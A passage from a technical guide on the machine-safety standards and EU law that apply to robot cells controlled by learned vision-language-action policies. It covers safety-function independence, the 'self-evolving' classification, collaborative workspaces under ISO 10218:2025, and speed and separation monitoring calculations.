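The integrator has to add up the dangerous failure rates along the chain, as for the gate function. The camera, the computer and the circuit that cuts motor power all have parts that break at rates engineers can estimate, but the network can miss a person even when nothing has broken. ISO/IEC use the term systematic failure for a failure that has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or a procedure. If the network misses a crouching worker in a brown coat against a stack of cardboard, it will probably miss the same worker in the same conditions tomorrow. A second computer running a copy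 of the network guards against a broken computer, but both copies will miss the worker. For AI that cannot directly meet the existing functional safety standards, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage procedure with acceptance criteria for each stage. Standards for the sensors that keep robots away from people add their own rules for qualifying a detector.

When a VLA has learned to avoid people and a certified scanner also stops the arm, it is arguable whether the VLA is controlled equipment or part of a safety function. The argument for controlled equipment is that the scanner provides all the necessary protection. If it covers every approach and trips far enough out, the arm stops in time whether the policy was steering it away from a person or straight at them. Avoidance then mainly helps production by reducing protective stops. Calling avoidance a safety function would also create a bad incentive,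 because an integrator could reduce the paperwork by retraining the policy to ignore people.

One argument for treating the policy as part of the safety function is that it may prevent collisions the scanner would miss. A scanner typically monitors a flat plane near the floor, and a worker who leans over a table may have their head much closer to the arm than their feet are to the scanner's boundary. The policy's cameras might detect this. If the integrator cites six months of trial running without a collision, the policy may be partly responsible for that record. Workers also get used to an arm that swerves, so they stand closer and lean in further, and they will keep doing so after an update that happens to remove the swerving. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by a French organisation that follows European rules on occupational risks, lists an autonomous anti-collision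 device among its examples of AI that affects safety.

A safety case explicitly credits the policy when it includes the policy's performance in the failure-rate calculation. Suppose the scanner's stop function fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c, but the cell needs PL d. The integrator might argue that the policy avoids nine people out of ten, so only a tenth of the scanner's failures matter, and claim 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is PL d. This multiplication is valid only if the policy fails independently of the scanner and its success rate holds for the people who actually enter the cell. A misplaced pallet stack could hide someone from both. Nine out of ten is also an average, and the people the policy fails to avoid may mostly be those who are crouching or carrying something large.

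The better argument is for treating the policy as controlled equipment, but the integrator has to justify this by validating the cell with the policy's avoidance switched off. That means driving the arm at its highest permitted speed towards a test object as the object crosses the scanner's boundary, and closing the scanner's blind spots with conventional measures such as a fixed panel. If the arm always stops in time, avoidance is an extra benefit that the safety case should not use to justify any distance, speed or accepted risk. If the cell is safe only with avoidance switched on, the policy is part of the safety function, regardless of its label in the handbook.

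By the same test, a safety filter (a layer that blocks or alters a policy's unsafe motions) is part of the safety function if the safety case relies on it.

### What independence requires

A policy counts as controlled equipment only if nothing it does can weaken the safety functions. This first requires separate hardware. A VLA usually runs on a computer with a graphics processor, which can crash, overheat or fall behind, and these failures must not delay a stop. The gate switch and the scanner should therefore connect directly to the safety controller, which should be able to cut power to the motors without any action by the policy's computer.

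Sensing should be separate too. If a person detector shares a camera with the policy, a smeared lens or a knocked mount can degrade both at once, and the arm may then move toward someone just as the detector fails to detect them. Separate sensors reduce this risk, though dust, glare or an obstacle can still affect several of them.

Even when the safety settings are locked, the policy can alter what a safety function does through ordinary signals. For example, some scanners switch between protective fields depending on where the arm is working, monitoring the left side of the cell while the arm is on the left. If the policy's software supplies the arm's location, a wrong report makes the scanner monitor the wrong side, so the software has unintentionally become part of the safety function. The location should instead come from the safety function that monitors the arm's position.

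If the controller applies its speed limit at the tip of whichever tool the program has selected, a policy that selects a short tool while a long one is fitted can move the real tip faster than the limit allows. Typing "keep away from people" into the prompt of a vision-language-action (VLA) model gives no protection, because it sets no safety parameter.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the manufacturer to fix the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. It also forbids the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules, including during a learning phase, where this could lead to a hazardous situation. Training on the real arm may therefore change the policy's network parameters, but not the speed limit that applies during training.

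A policy's computer also needs network connections for updates, logging and remote operators, and each is a possible way into the cell's controls. ISO 10218:2025 covers cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. The European Union requires that connecting another device not create a hazard, and that safety-critical software be identified and protected against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must keep evidence of any intervention in its software, and a record of each safety software version for five years after its upload.

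The checksum comparison that OSHA recommends detects a change only after it has been made. Preventing changes requires access control, such as a password that the policy's computer does not store, or a key switch on the safety controller. A checksum also protects better against mistakes than against attackers, because someone who can replace the controller's software may be able to make it display the old checksum.

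The European standards bodies were aiming to publish EN 50742, a standard for this part of the law that covers protection against corruption, in October 2026, according to April draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Many position papers had asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, but the Commission did not expect to grant one.

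### What the AI documents leave out

ISO/TR 22100-5, the technical report on machine learning in machinery, deals with a learned policy only as controlled equipment. It covers applications that stay within specified limits. It excludes AI in safety-related sensors and controls, and systems meant to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. The examples in the European edition (CEN, 2022) are a packaging robot, a machine that sprays herbicide and one that removes laser-cut parts.

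Whether a VLA fits within that scope depends on what enforces the limits. If the safety controller stops the arm at the edge of its restricted space, the machine acts within specified limits even though nobody can predict its path. If we expect the arm to stay inside only because it did so in training, the limit is just an expectation about the network's behavior, and the risk assessment method in ISO/TR 22100-5 has no firm basis. The person detector falls outside that document's scope.

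TR 5469 covers the detector, but like any technical report it offers information and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. TS 22440 should go further. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, and BSI's notice describes Part 2 as guidance that also considers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

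### EU law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and will apply from 20 January 2027. The text first printed in 2023 gave 14 January, and the European Union's consolidated version, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), includes the correction. The regulation puts the main duties on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who makes a machine to sell or to use in their own business. For a robot cell, the manufacturer is the integrator, or the factory if it assembles the cell itself.

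The manufacturer must meet a list of essential health and safety requirements. Most manufacturers then assess the machine themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Manufacturers of machines in the higher-risk categories listed in Annex I of the Regulation may have to involve a notified body, an outside testing and certification organisation designated by a national government.

Annex I has two parts. Products in Part A always require a notified body. Part B includes ordinary devices that detect people and the logic units for safety functions. For Part B products, the manufacturer does not need a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the EU has published for this purpose.

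Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components "ensuring safety functions" that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately, and applies only to that system. The European Union lists these systems because of their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. An integrator who builds in a detector that already has third-party certification does not need to certify the machine again just because it contains that detector.

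Because of the words "ensuring safety functions", a VLA behind a fence is not on the list, even if it retrains itself every night. The person detector may belong on it. The avoiding policy is a less clear case, because the Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A policy trained to swerve in order to prevent collisions may perform such a function, even if the scanner would be enough on its own. An integrator who wants the policy to count as controlled equipment should therefore record why the avoidance is there, as well as showing that the cell is safe without it.

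### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers networks that learn during development and then run with fixed parameters, as most networks in machines do.

On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep changing in use. The best support for this is the wording, since if every trained model were self-evolving, the drafters could have written just "machine learning". The essential requirements also refer to a machine's learning phase, and to hazards that may arise over its life from an intended evolution of its behaviour. Recital 55, in the Regulation's preamble, excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on third-party assessment, and a frozen network no longer learns.

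Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, under which a model frozen after training still counts because its behaviour came from learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business if this reading prevailed, but the argument has support in the text. Two of the EU's four reasons for the listing, data dependency and opacity, apply equally to a frozen network. To be excluded under recital 55, software must also be both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and a trained detector isn't programmed in the ordinary sense, since nobody wrote its rules.

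The narrow reading better fits the word "evolving", but the broad one better fits the reasons for the rule, so neither rules out the other. For a frozen person detector, the practical difference between the two readings depends on who supplies the detector.

| Frozen person detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold as a separate product | Part B: a notified body unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Part A: always a notified body |
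| Trained by the integrator and built into the cell | Probably not listed, so the integrator assesses it | Part A: a notified body for the detector |

For a detector sold separately, the dispute matters little at present. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation, so a supplier would struggle to show that standards fully cover a trained detector, and would need a notified body on either reading. It matters most for an integrator who trains a detector on images from the factory floor. On the narrow reading, this detector could protect workers without any outside assessment, although a certified commercial product would have been through one.

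No official answer exists yet. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of an official guide on 5 November, including one on protection against corruption. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions. The official guide will not be binding, so a court could still read the term differently. Until there is an official answer, an integrator with a home-made detector would be prudent to budget for a notified body.

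Even a frozen network can change when someone loads a new version. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the software updates the manufacturer foresees. Updating the bracket policy behind its fence changes little, as long as the limits stay the same. Updating the detector replaces part of the safety function, so evidence gathered on the old network can't be used to establish how many people the new one will miss.

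The term "self-evolving behaviour" also has consequences outside Annex I. Machines with such behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space", whether or not the learning part has a safety function. A position limit in the safety controller can keep a fenced VLA within its movement space. Keeping it within its defined task is harder if the policy accepts any written instruction, so an integrator may want to restrict operators to a fixed list of instructions.

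### When a malfunction could injure someone

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, places duties on the suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including rules on risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the Commission to write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply, once such standards exist.

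From January 2027, a notified body will have to assess self-evolving safety components, but the detailed requirements on matters such as training data may not arrive until 2028, about a year and a half later. Until then, the body will have the Regulation's general rules on control systems to work with.

For a learned policy, the more awkward change in the 2026 text concerns the term "safety component". Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must be intended for a safety function, so a VLA that only moves brackets is not one. The AI Act's definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation, performance optimisation and convenience. The amendment's next paragraph overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger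 health and safety.

Once people share the arm's space, a developer and a worker's lawyer could both find support in this text. The developer could argue that the VLA's purpose is automation, and that the preamble ties a safety function to the purpose the provider gives the system. The lawyer could reply that the override exists for this case, because a policy that drives a sharp bracket into someone's hand has malfunctioned and caused an injury, whatever its purpose.

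Whether a policy counts as a safety component depends largely on whether "would endanger" takes the other safeguards into account. If it doesn't, nearly every policy that moves a strong arm would be a safety component, even behind a fence, because its motions would be dangerous without the fence. The exclusion for automation would then have almost nothing left to exclude, so this reading is hard to accept. If the safeguards do count, the fenced VLA is outside the definition as far as people are concerned, and so is the avoiding policy if the scanner really is enough. The VLA could still wreck the fixture, which is property, but the overriding paragraph mentions only health and safety.

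A policy is most likely to fall within the definition when the cell allows the robot to touch people. A force limit may keep a blunt push harmless, but the policy decides whether the bracket's flat side or its edge faces the worker. If nothing else prevents contact with the edge, a wrong choice by the policy can cut someone even if every safety function works as specified. The credit test gives the same result, since a random number generator in the policy's place would sometimes turn the edge toward the worker.

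However, a system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the machine also belongs to a category for which Annex I provides third-party assessment. The machine meets this second condition even if harmonised standards would let the manufacturer avoid that assessment, as a UK government memorandum explains in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law also applies. The UK government expects few machines to meet both conditions for now.

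Annex I does not list ordinary robot cells. A cell could contain a listed machine, such as a metalworking press that a worker unloads by hand, but the bracket cell with its clamp does not. The machine learning entries in Part A would cover the bracket cell only if the policy ensured a safety function. A VLA that could cut a worker while doing its normal job may therefore be a safety component under the AI Act without being subject to the high-risk duties or to assessment by a notified body.

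The integrator would then be the only party obliged to assess the cell before it goes into use, and the essential requirements would still apply in full. One of these, which the European Union wrote for shared spaces, requires measures against dangerous contact with moving parts to suit the way people and the machine work together. The Regulation distinguishes people who only share a space with a machine from people who interact with it.

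## What ISO 10218:2025 counts as shared space, and when presence is unstructured

Under the new definitions in ISO 10218:2025, a collaborative task is a "portion of the robot sequence" during which the robot application and one or more operators are "within the same safeguarded space". An application with at least one such task is a collaborative application. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article by the safety-switch maker IDEC, quotes these definitions.

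One collaborative task makes an application collaborative. If a worker reaches into the bracket cell once an hour to lift finished parts off the fixture while the arm goes on sorting in the bin, the application is collaborative, even though the arm works alone for the other 59 minutes.

ISO 10218:2025 defines shared space by where people are, whether or not the robot is moving. The 2012 American standard was narrower. It defined a collaborative workspace as one where robot and human could perform tasks "simultaneously", according to an engineer who quoted it in a question to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Ask the Experts* (2020). In the engineer's cell, the robot worked at one spot and then drew back without leaving the workspace, and a person stepped in to work at the same spot. The engineer could not tell whether that was collaborative. Under the 2025 wording it is, because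 both are in the safeguarded space at once. In *Guidelines for safe collaborative robot design and implementation*, from the Australian state regulator SafeWork NSW, "cooperation" means taking turns on one task, and "collaboration" means working hand in hand at the same moment. The term used in a brochure is therefore a poor guide to whether the arm moves near people.

ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely share space with a robot depends on the whole application. A shared cell therefore does not need a special kind of arm. Under ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the safety functions that make sharing possible can be in the arm, in a separate protective device, or in both. A large welding arm that cannot sense contact could work near people if scanners stop it in time. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025)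 of INAIL, Italy's institute for workplace accident insurance, conclude that any type of industrial robot could in theory be used in a collaborative application.

The task program is part of the application too. Under learned control, the policy replaces that program, so it is arguably part of the application that the integrator has to validate as fit for sharing. This makes little difference behind a fence, but in a shared cell a new version of the policy could invalidate the earlier tests.

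### Four arrangements that look alike

A fenceless cell is not necessarily collaborative, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. The bracket cell could operate without a fence and still never have a person near the moving arm.

With the fence in place, opening the gate stops the arm. If an integrator replaces the fence with a laser scanner that triggers a protective stop when someone steps into its field, the cell looks open, but entering it still interrupts the sequence. Either way, no part of the sequence is meant to run with a person inside, so on the most natural reading the cell has no collaborative task.

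At a loading station, by contrast, workers enter as part of the sequence. The arm fills the fixture, withdraws and waits while a worker takes the parts. Its motors stay powered so that it can resume quickly, and a safety function called monitored standstill triggers a protective stop if the arm moves. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, matches this function to the "operational stop" in EU machinery law, which leaves the power on and therefore needs monitoring.

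Monitored standstill, then called safety-rated monitored stop, used to be one of four recognised methods of collaboration. Nelson Shea and Baek, both of Universal Robots, pointed out that the robot or the person moves, never both, and that the cell still needs the safeguarding of a traditional robot. The 2025 edition lists monitored standstill with the general safety functions, and Ferraro and colleagues note that it is no longer a collaborative capability. Some coverage of the new edition, including Manufacturing Dive's, still counts four methods. The loading station seems to meet the definition of a collaborative task, since person and robot are in the same space, but it needs no method for moving near people because the arm stands still.

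A learned policy makes monitored standstill harder to rely on, because a hand in the camera's view or the removal of a stuck bracket can prompt a new command. If a command gets through and the arm accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second before the safety function reacts, then brakes at the same rate, it travels 5 centimetres, which is enough to pin a finger. The safety controller should therefore block motion commands throughout the standstill, and the signal to resume should not come from the policy. The fixture's clamp needs its own stop, because it can close on a hand while the arm is still.

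In true shared motion, the arm keeps working while someone is inside. The table compares all four arrangements with the premises that make a fenced cell safe.

| Premise of the fenced cell | Fence | Scanner that stops the arm on entry | Monitored standstill | Shared motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is within the arm's reach while it moves | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Loses |
| The arm stops before an entering person gets to it | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps only where sensors enforce a distance |
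| The arm, parts and emissions stay inside | Keeps | Keeps for the arm if a safety function limits its position, loses for thrown parts | Loses for thrown parts at the open side | Loses |
| Nobody is inside when the arm starts again | Keeps, with a restart check | Keeps if sensors cover the whole floor | Keeps if sensors confirm each exit | Loses |

The restart premise is much harder to uphold at a loading station than behind a fence. One visit a minute for 6,000 hours a year makes 360,000 restarts. At the invented rate of one mistaken reset in 100,000 entries, a station that relied on someone looking to see whether it was clear would restart with a person inside three or four times a year, so sensors have to confirm that the worker has left.

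### Moving while someone is inside

Part 2 now has three methods for shared motion. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that a moving robot never reaches a person. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Hand-guided control (HGC) lets a person steer the arm directly.

A typical hand-guided task starts with the arm bringing a heavy part to a handover point and stopping. A worker steps in, takes a handle near the tool, squeezes an enabling device and guides the part into place. The worker then lets go and leaves, and the arm resumes automatic operation. Ferraro and colleagues note that Class II robots always have a three-position enabling device, whereas the integrator of a Class I robot may have to add one. BSI matches the clauses on hand guiding to legal requirements on control devices, ergonomics and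 vibration. Ergonomics and vibration matter because a worker may hold the handle all day, much like a power tool.

The enabling device protects the person holding it. It gives much less protection to a colleague on the far side of the arm, where the holder may not see the elbow swing, so the integrator has to keep other people away or protect them by another method.

A learned policy may be inactive while a worker steers, but a developer could use a network to interpret the worker's push, for instance to steady the path. The test from the previous section applies here too. If a random number generator replaced the network and jerked the handle about, the speed limit and the enabling device would have to be enough to prevent an injury. Otherwise the network is part of the safety function.

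A cell can combine methods, such as speed and separation monitoring while the worker walks up and hand guiding once the worker is at the handle. The standard has a separate clause on transitions between methods, where the risk is that one protection switches off before the next is working. Software that decides which method applies is performing a safety function, so the learned policy should not make that decision.

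### Why a Class I robot is not automatically safe to share

An arm that exceeds any one of the Class I limits (10 kilograms of moving parts, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons) belongs to Class II and needs safety functions of PL d instead of PL b. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, says in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Class I is intended for very weak robots, and he expects the vast majority of robots to be in Class II.

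The limits apply to what the arm can physically do. Ferraro and colleagues explain that limits imposed by the robot's own safety functions do not count, so setting a low speed does not make a large arm a Class I robot. This makes sense because a heavy arm held to 250 millimetres per second gives people time to step back, but if it traps a hand against the fixture, its motors may keep pushing with far more than 50 newtons.

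Even a true Class I arm can injure someone, because the classification covers the arm without its gripper or workpiece. Ferraro and colleagues trace the 50-newton limit to a University of Mainz study of when pressure starts to hurt, in which 50 newtons was below the threshold for every part of the body studied. Over a contact area of half a square centimetre, that force produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which they also put below the threshold. But a bracket's edge might touch the skin over an area 10 millimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, where the same force produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre.

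Guidance from the University of York suggests kinetic energy as one measure for describing shared cells. The arm's kinetic energy doesn't account for every hazard. A Class I arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms carries about 0.3 joules at 250 millimetres per second, but a two-kilogram bracket that slips out of the gripper a metre above someone's foot lands with about 20 joules. The arm's energy also leaves out the hazards from sharp edges, hot tools and laser beams.

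The class also affects reliability, because a PL b stop may fail dangerously far more often than a PL d one. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 sets a default of PL d for protective stops and the reduced-speed limit, and PL c for emergency stops. An integrator may choose a different level only after a more thorough risk assessment. If a cell needs a PL d stop and its Class I arm supplies a PL b one, the integrator has to bring the stop up to PL d.

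Adding a better component in series does not raise a stop function's performance level. In an example from Ferraro and colleagues, a function that combines a PL b robot stop with a PL c gripper stop reaches PL b at most when the parts' failure rates are unknown. The integrator can add an independent external safety function, or choose an arm whose stop circuit has redundancy or checks itself for faults. For some high-risk jobs it may be simpler to buy a Class II arm, which already has PL d functions.

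### What the design cannot fix

All three methods depend on assumptions about the people nearby. Their presence is unstructured when designers cannot fix their number, timing, position, posture or training in advance.

The number of people matters because a second person can be hidden behind the first, or be where the arm goes when it moves away from the first. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the integrator must now state the number of persons in the handbook for an SSM application. Timing determines whether the arm is parked or in mid-swing when somebody arrives. Position determines whether a person has room to step back or is standing against a pillar. Posture determines which part of the body the arm would hit, since a crouching worker's head may be level with the gripper. Someone without training may not know that a stationary arm can start again, and may not have read the warnings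 in the handbook.

The design fixes one of these only if it still holds when someone does something unexpected. A steel panel fixes a person's position, and so does a scanner that stops the arm when someone crosses a yellow line on the floor. The line alone doesn't, because people step over it. Similarly, a training course fixes who knows the rules only if the cell also keeps out everyone who hasn't taken it.

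How often people enter a cell is separate from whether their presence is unstructured. The University of York guidance proposes describing shared cells by rate of access, which is useful for estimating exposure. But an operator who steps up to the same bench 400 times a shift can be easier to protect than someone who wanders in once a month.

In one example, a trained operator collects finished brackets at a marked station. Side panels leave room for one person, a table keeps the operator's body away from the fixture, and the arm stops before a shutter opens. This setup fixes the number of people, their timing and position, and most of their posture. The protection holds even if an untrained colleague takes over. It fails only if the operator can get around it, for example by crawling under the table to pick up a dropped bracket, which a panel below the tabletop would prevent.

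A forklift driver passing the same cell is harder to protect if the aisle side is open. The driver does not work with the robot, may come at any time, and moves much faster than a pedestrian. At 10 kilometres per hour, a truck covers 1.4 metres in the half second that the example arm takes to stop. The light curtain in the earlier example stood 978 millimetres from the hazard zone, a distance that assumed walking speed. The truck may also carry a load that hides someone on foot. Axelent, which sells machine fencing, recommends separating shared workspaces from walkways and drive passages with barriers. The advice is sound, though the company profits from it. A strong enough barrier along the aisle keeps trucks out of the cell, and the robot no longer has to stop every time one goes by.

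A night cleaner is likely to be alone, may work for a contractor, and has to go where operators don't, such as under the table. The cleaner might kneel, move a scanner to wipe behind it, or hang a coat over it. Most shared cells can't deal with any of this while the arm is running, and a cell with a learned policy may well run at night to gather practice data. Cleaning is easy to foresee, so the integrator has to plan for it by locking off the arm's power, which makes the cell an ordinary stopped machine for the half hour that cleaning takes.

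Visitors' behaviour is the least predictable. On a guided tour, a visitor may stop to take a photograph, touch the arm because it looks friendly, or bring a child. A barrier that keeps the tour on a walkway prevents visitors from reaching the robot. Without one, the design places no limits on what a visitor does.

### Where the standard stops

The operator, driver and cleaner are working adults in a workplace closed to the public, so ISO 10218 covers them, however unpredictable they are. Part 2's exclusion of forklift trucks applies to robots used as lifting machinery, not to people driving past.

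The visitor's case is less clear. In Part 1, ISO (2025) describes an industrial environment as one where the public is excluded. The wording in the introduction to Part 2 is "excluded or restricted", which leaves room for an escorted factory tour. But Part 2 does not cover hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". A customer's engineer on a business trip is a working adult and probably within the standard, though untrained. A retired couple or a child visiting on an open day is outside it if they can walk up to the arm.

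ISO 10218:2025 counts a robot arm on a mobile platform as an industrial robot but does not cover the hazards of the platform's travel. A closed hospital laboratory can fall within the standard, because ISO does not treat laboratory automation as medical use.

In the EU, integrators lose a legal advantage when they leave the standard's scope. According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026 as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027. A cell that complies with them is therefore presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover, but BSI notes that this presumption holds only within the standard's scope. If an integrator lets visitors walk among moving robots, compliance with ISO 10218 does not create that presumption for the hazards to them, and the integrator has to show by other means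 that they are safe.

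## Keeping the robot away from people: speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) lets a worker inspect finished parts beside an open bracket cell while the arm keeps sorting. Sensors measure how far people are from the arm. A safety function slows the arm as that distance shrinks and stops it when the distance is too short.

The safety case for such a cell depends on the arm stopping within the distance the integrator calculated and on the sensors detecting every person in time.

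### The protective separation distance

A technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, introduced the formula for the shortest permissible distance between a person and a moving arm. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 puts it in a normative annex, so an integrator who claims to comply with the standard must now use it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the original version:

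Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person travels while the system reacts and the arm brakes. According to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, the calculation assumes a speed of 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 at distances under half a metre, unless sensors measure the person's actual speed.
- Sr is how far the arm travels during the reaction time, before the brakes act.
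- Ss is the braking distance.
- C is the intrusion allowance, which covers how far a hand can get into the sensing field before the sensor responds. It plays the same part as DDS in the light curtain formula.
- Zd and Zr allow for measurement errors in the positions of the person and the arm.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) considers a small arm that moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. It allows 8 centimetres for intrusion and 2 centimetres for each measurement error. The paper assumes that people approach at only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. If the arm brakes evenly, the required separation is about 35 centimetres. At the usual approach speed of 1.6 metres per second it would be 53 centimetres, so an integrator who assumes the lower speed needs a good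 reason to expect that nobody will lunge.

The formula can also be solved for the arm's speed, which gives the fastest permissible approach at a given distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write the limit as

v = √(vh² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − vh

Here d is the current distance, vh the person's speed, T the reaction time and a the arm's braking rate. C now covers the measurement errors as well as the intrusion allowance. The table shows the speed limits when vh is 1.6 metres per second, T is 0.15 seconds, a is 2.5 metres per second squared and C is 0.25 metres. It also shows how much each term contributes to each distance.

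| Distance to the person | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible speed towards the person | 0.01 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| Person's travel | 248 mm | 601 mm | 1,142 mm |
| Arm's travel during the reaction | 2 mm | 85 mm | 211 mm |
| Braking distance | 0 mm | 64 mm | 397 mm |
| Margin C | 250 mm | 250 mm | 250 mm |

At a separation of 2 metres, more than half of the distance allows for the person walking towards the arm. Better brakes help mainly by shortening the time in which the person can approach. Below 0.49 metres the arm has to stand still, because the margin and the person's travel during the reaction time use up the whole distance. Speed and separation monitoring therefore suits people who work near an arm much better than people who reach into its workspace.

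The limit applies to every point on the arm, including the elbow, and to every tracked point on the person's body. It restricts only speed toward the person, so an arm moving away can go faster.

### What the distance costs in production

Many factories use a simpler version. A laser scanner monitors a fixed protective field and a larger warning field. The arm slows down when someone enters the warning field and stops when someone enters the protective field. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that the largest protective field is not always the most productive. It allows the arm to move fast, but people who aren't working with the robot keep walking through the field and stopping the arm. A small field avoids these stops but forces the arm to move more slowly.

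Researchers recorded where people went in two production cells over several shifts and calculated how often each permissible protective field would have stopped the arm. For one cell, they recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The smaller field was acceptable because it still met the separation requirement. Records of where people usually stand can help an integrator choose between safe fields, but they can't justify a field that is too small to protect someone who enters only once a year.

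Parma and colleagues tried to recover more of the lost time by predicting people's movements. They compared three controllers. The conventional monitor kept the arm on its programmed path and applied the speed limit above. The other two used control barrier functions, a type of safety filter. One could move the arm off its path freely, while the other could slow the arm down and had to keep it within a set tolerance of the path.

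In simulation, all three controllers repeated the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours) with the same recording of human movement. The researchers also tested the two filters on a ceiling-mounted UR10e arm from Universal Robots. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a combined radar and camera sensor cross-checked the person's position.

| | Conventional monitor | Free evasion | Slowing, limited deviation |
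|---|---|---|---|
| Completed laps in simulation | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Average share of programmed speed | 15% | not applicable | 81% |
| Average path error, simulation | none by design | 38 mm | 14 mm |
| Average path error, real arm | not measured | 23 mm | 11 mm |

A lap took about six minutes with the conventional monitor, compared with 19 seconds with the controller with limited deviation. The speed and lap figures don't fit together well, because 15% of programmed speed should have given nearly 150 laps. On either measure, though, the monitor almost halted production. Free evasion was fastest but missed more than a third of the waypoints, so it would be useless for placing brackets in a fixture.

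The comparison probably exaggerates the loss in an ordinary cell, because the recorded person could not step back to let the arm work, as a real colleague might. The conventional monitor also assumed that the person was always approaching at walking speed, even when they were standing still.

The two filters avoid that assumption by using the person's measured speed and acceleration. They assume the acceleration stays constant while the arm stops, and rely on the 0.25-metre margin to cover any error. This is risky when someone stands still and then steps forward. An arm approaching a motionless worker at 1 metre per second needs 0.35 metres to stop, so with the margin the prediction permits a distance of 0.60 metres, while the conventional formula requires 1.48 metres. If the worker steps forward at 3 metres per second squared just after the measurement, they cover 0.45 metres in the 0.55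 seconds the arm needs to stop. An arm that only brakes would hit them while still moving. Updating the prediction 500 times a second starts the braking sooner but can't shorten it.

Tests on the real arm showed a related problem. The arm sometimes kept moving towards the person after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum. Parma and colleagues explain that the person's movement had changed faster than the arm could reverse, and suggest a larger margin. That is sensible, though it would lose some of the time saved. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only while people move as the model assumes.

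### When a learned policy drives the arm

As in a fenced cell, the stopping distance has to hold for the worst combination of pose, speed and load that a learned policy may command. A mistake in this distance is more dangerous in a shared cell because people are routinely close to the minimum distance from the robot.

Suppose the policy lifts four tangled brackets and the extra weight cuts the arm's braking rate from 2.5 to 1.5 metres per second squared. At 2 metres from a person, the speed limit should fall from 1.41 to 0.98 metres per second. A monitor that still uses the old braking rate will let the arm approach at 1.41 metres per second, which now requires a separation of 2.87 metres.

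ISO 10218-1:2025 offers two ways to get the stopping data. Some arms have a safety function that limits their stopping time or distance. Hartmann and colleagues report that for arms without one, the manufacturer has to supply measurements at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach, which makes 27 combinations. The safety function is the better choice for a learned policy because it enforces the limit during whatever motion the policy commands. The integrator still has to check that the function allows for the heaviest load.

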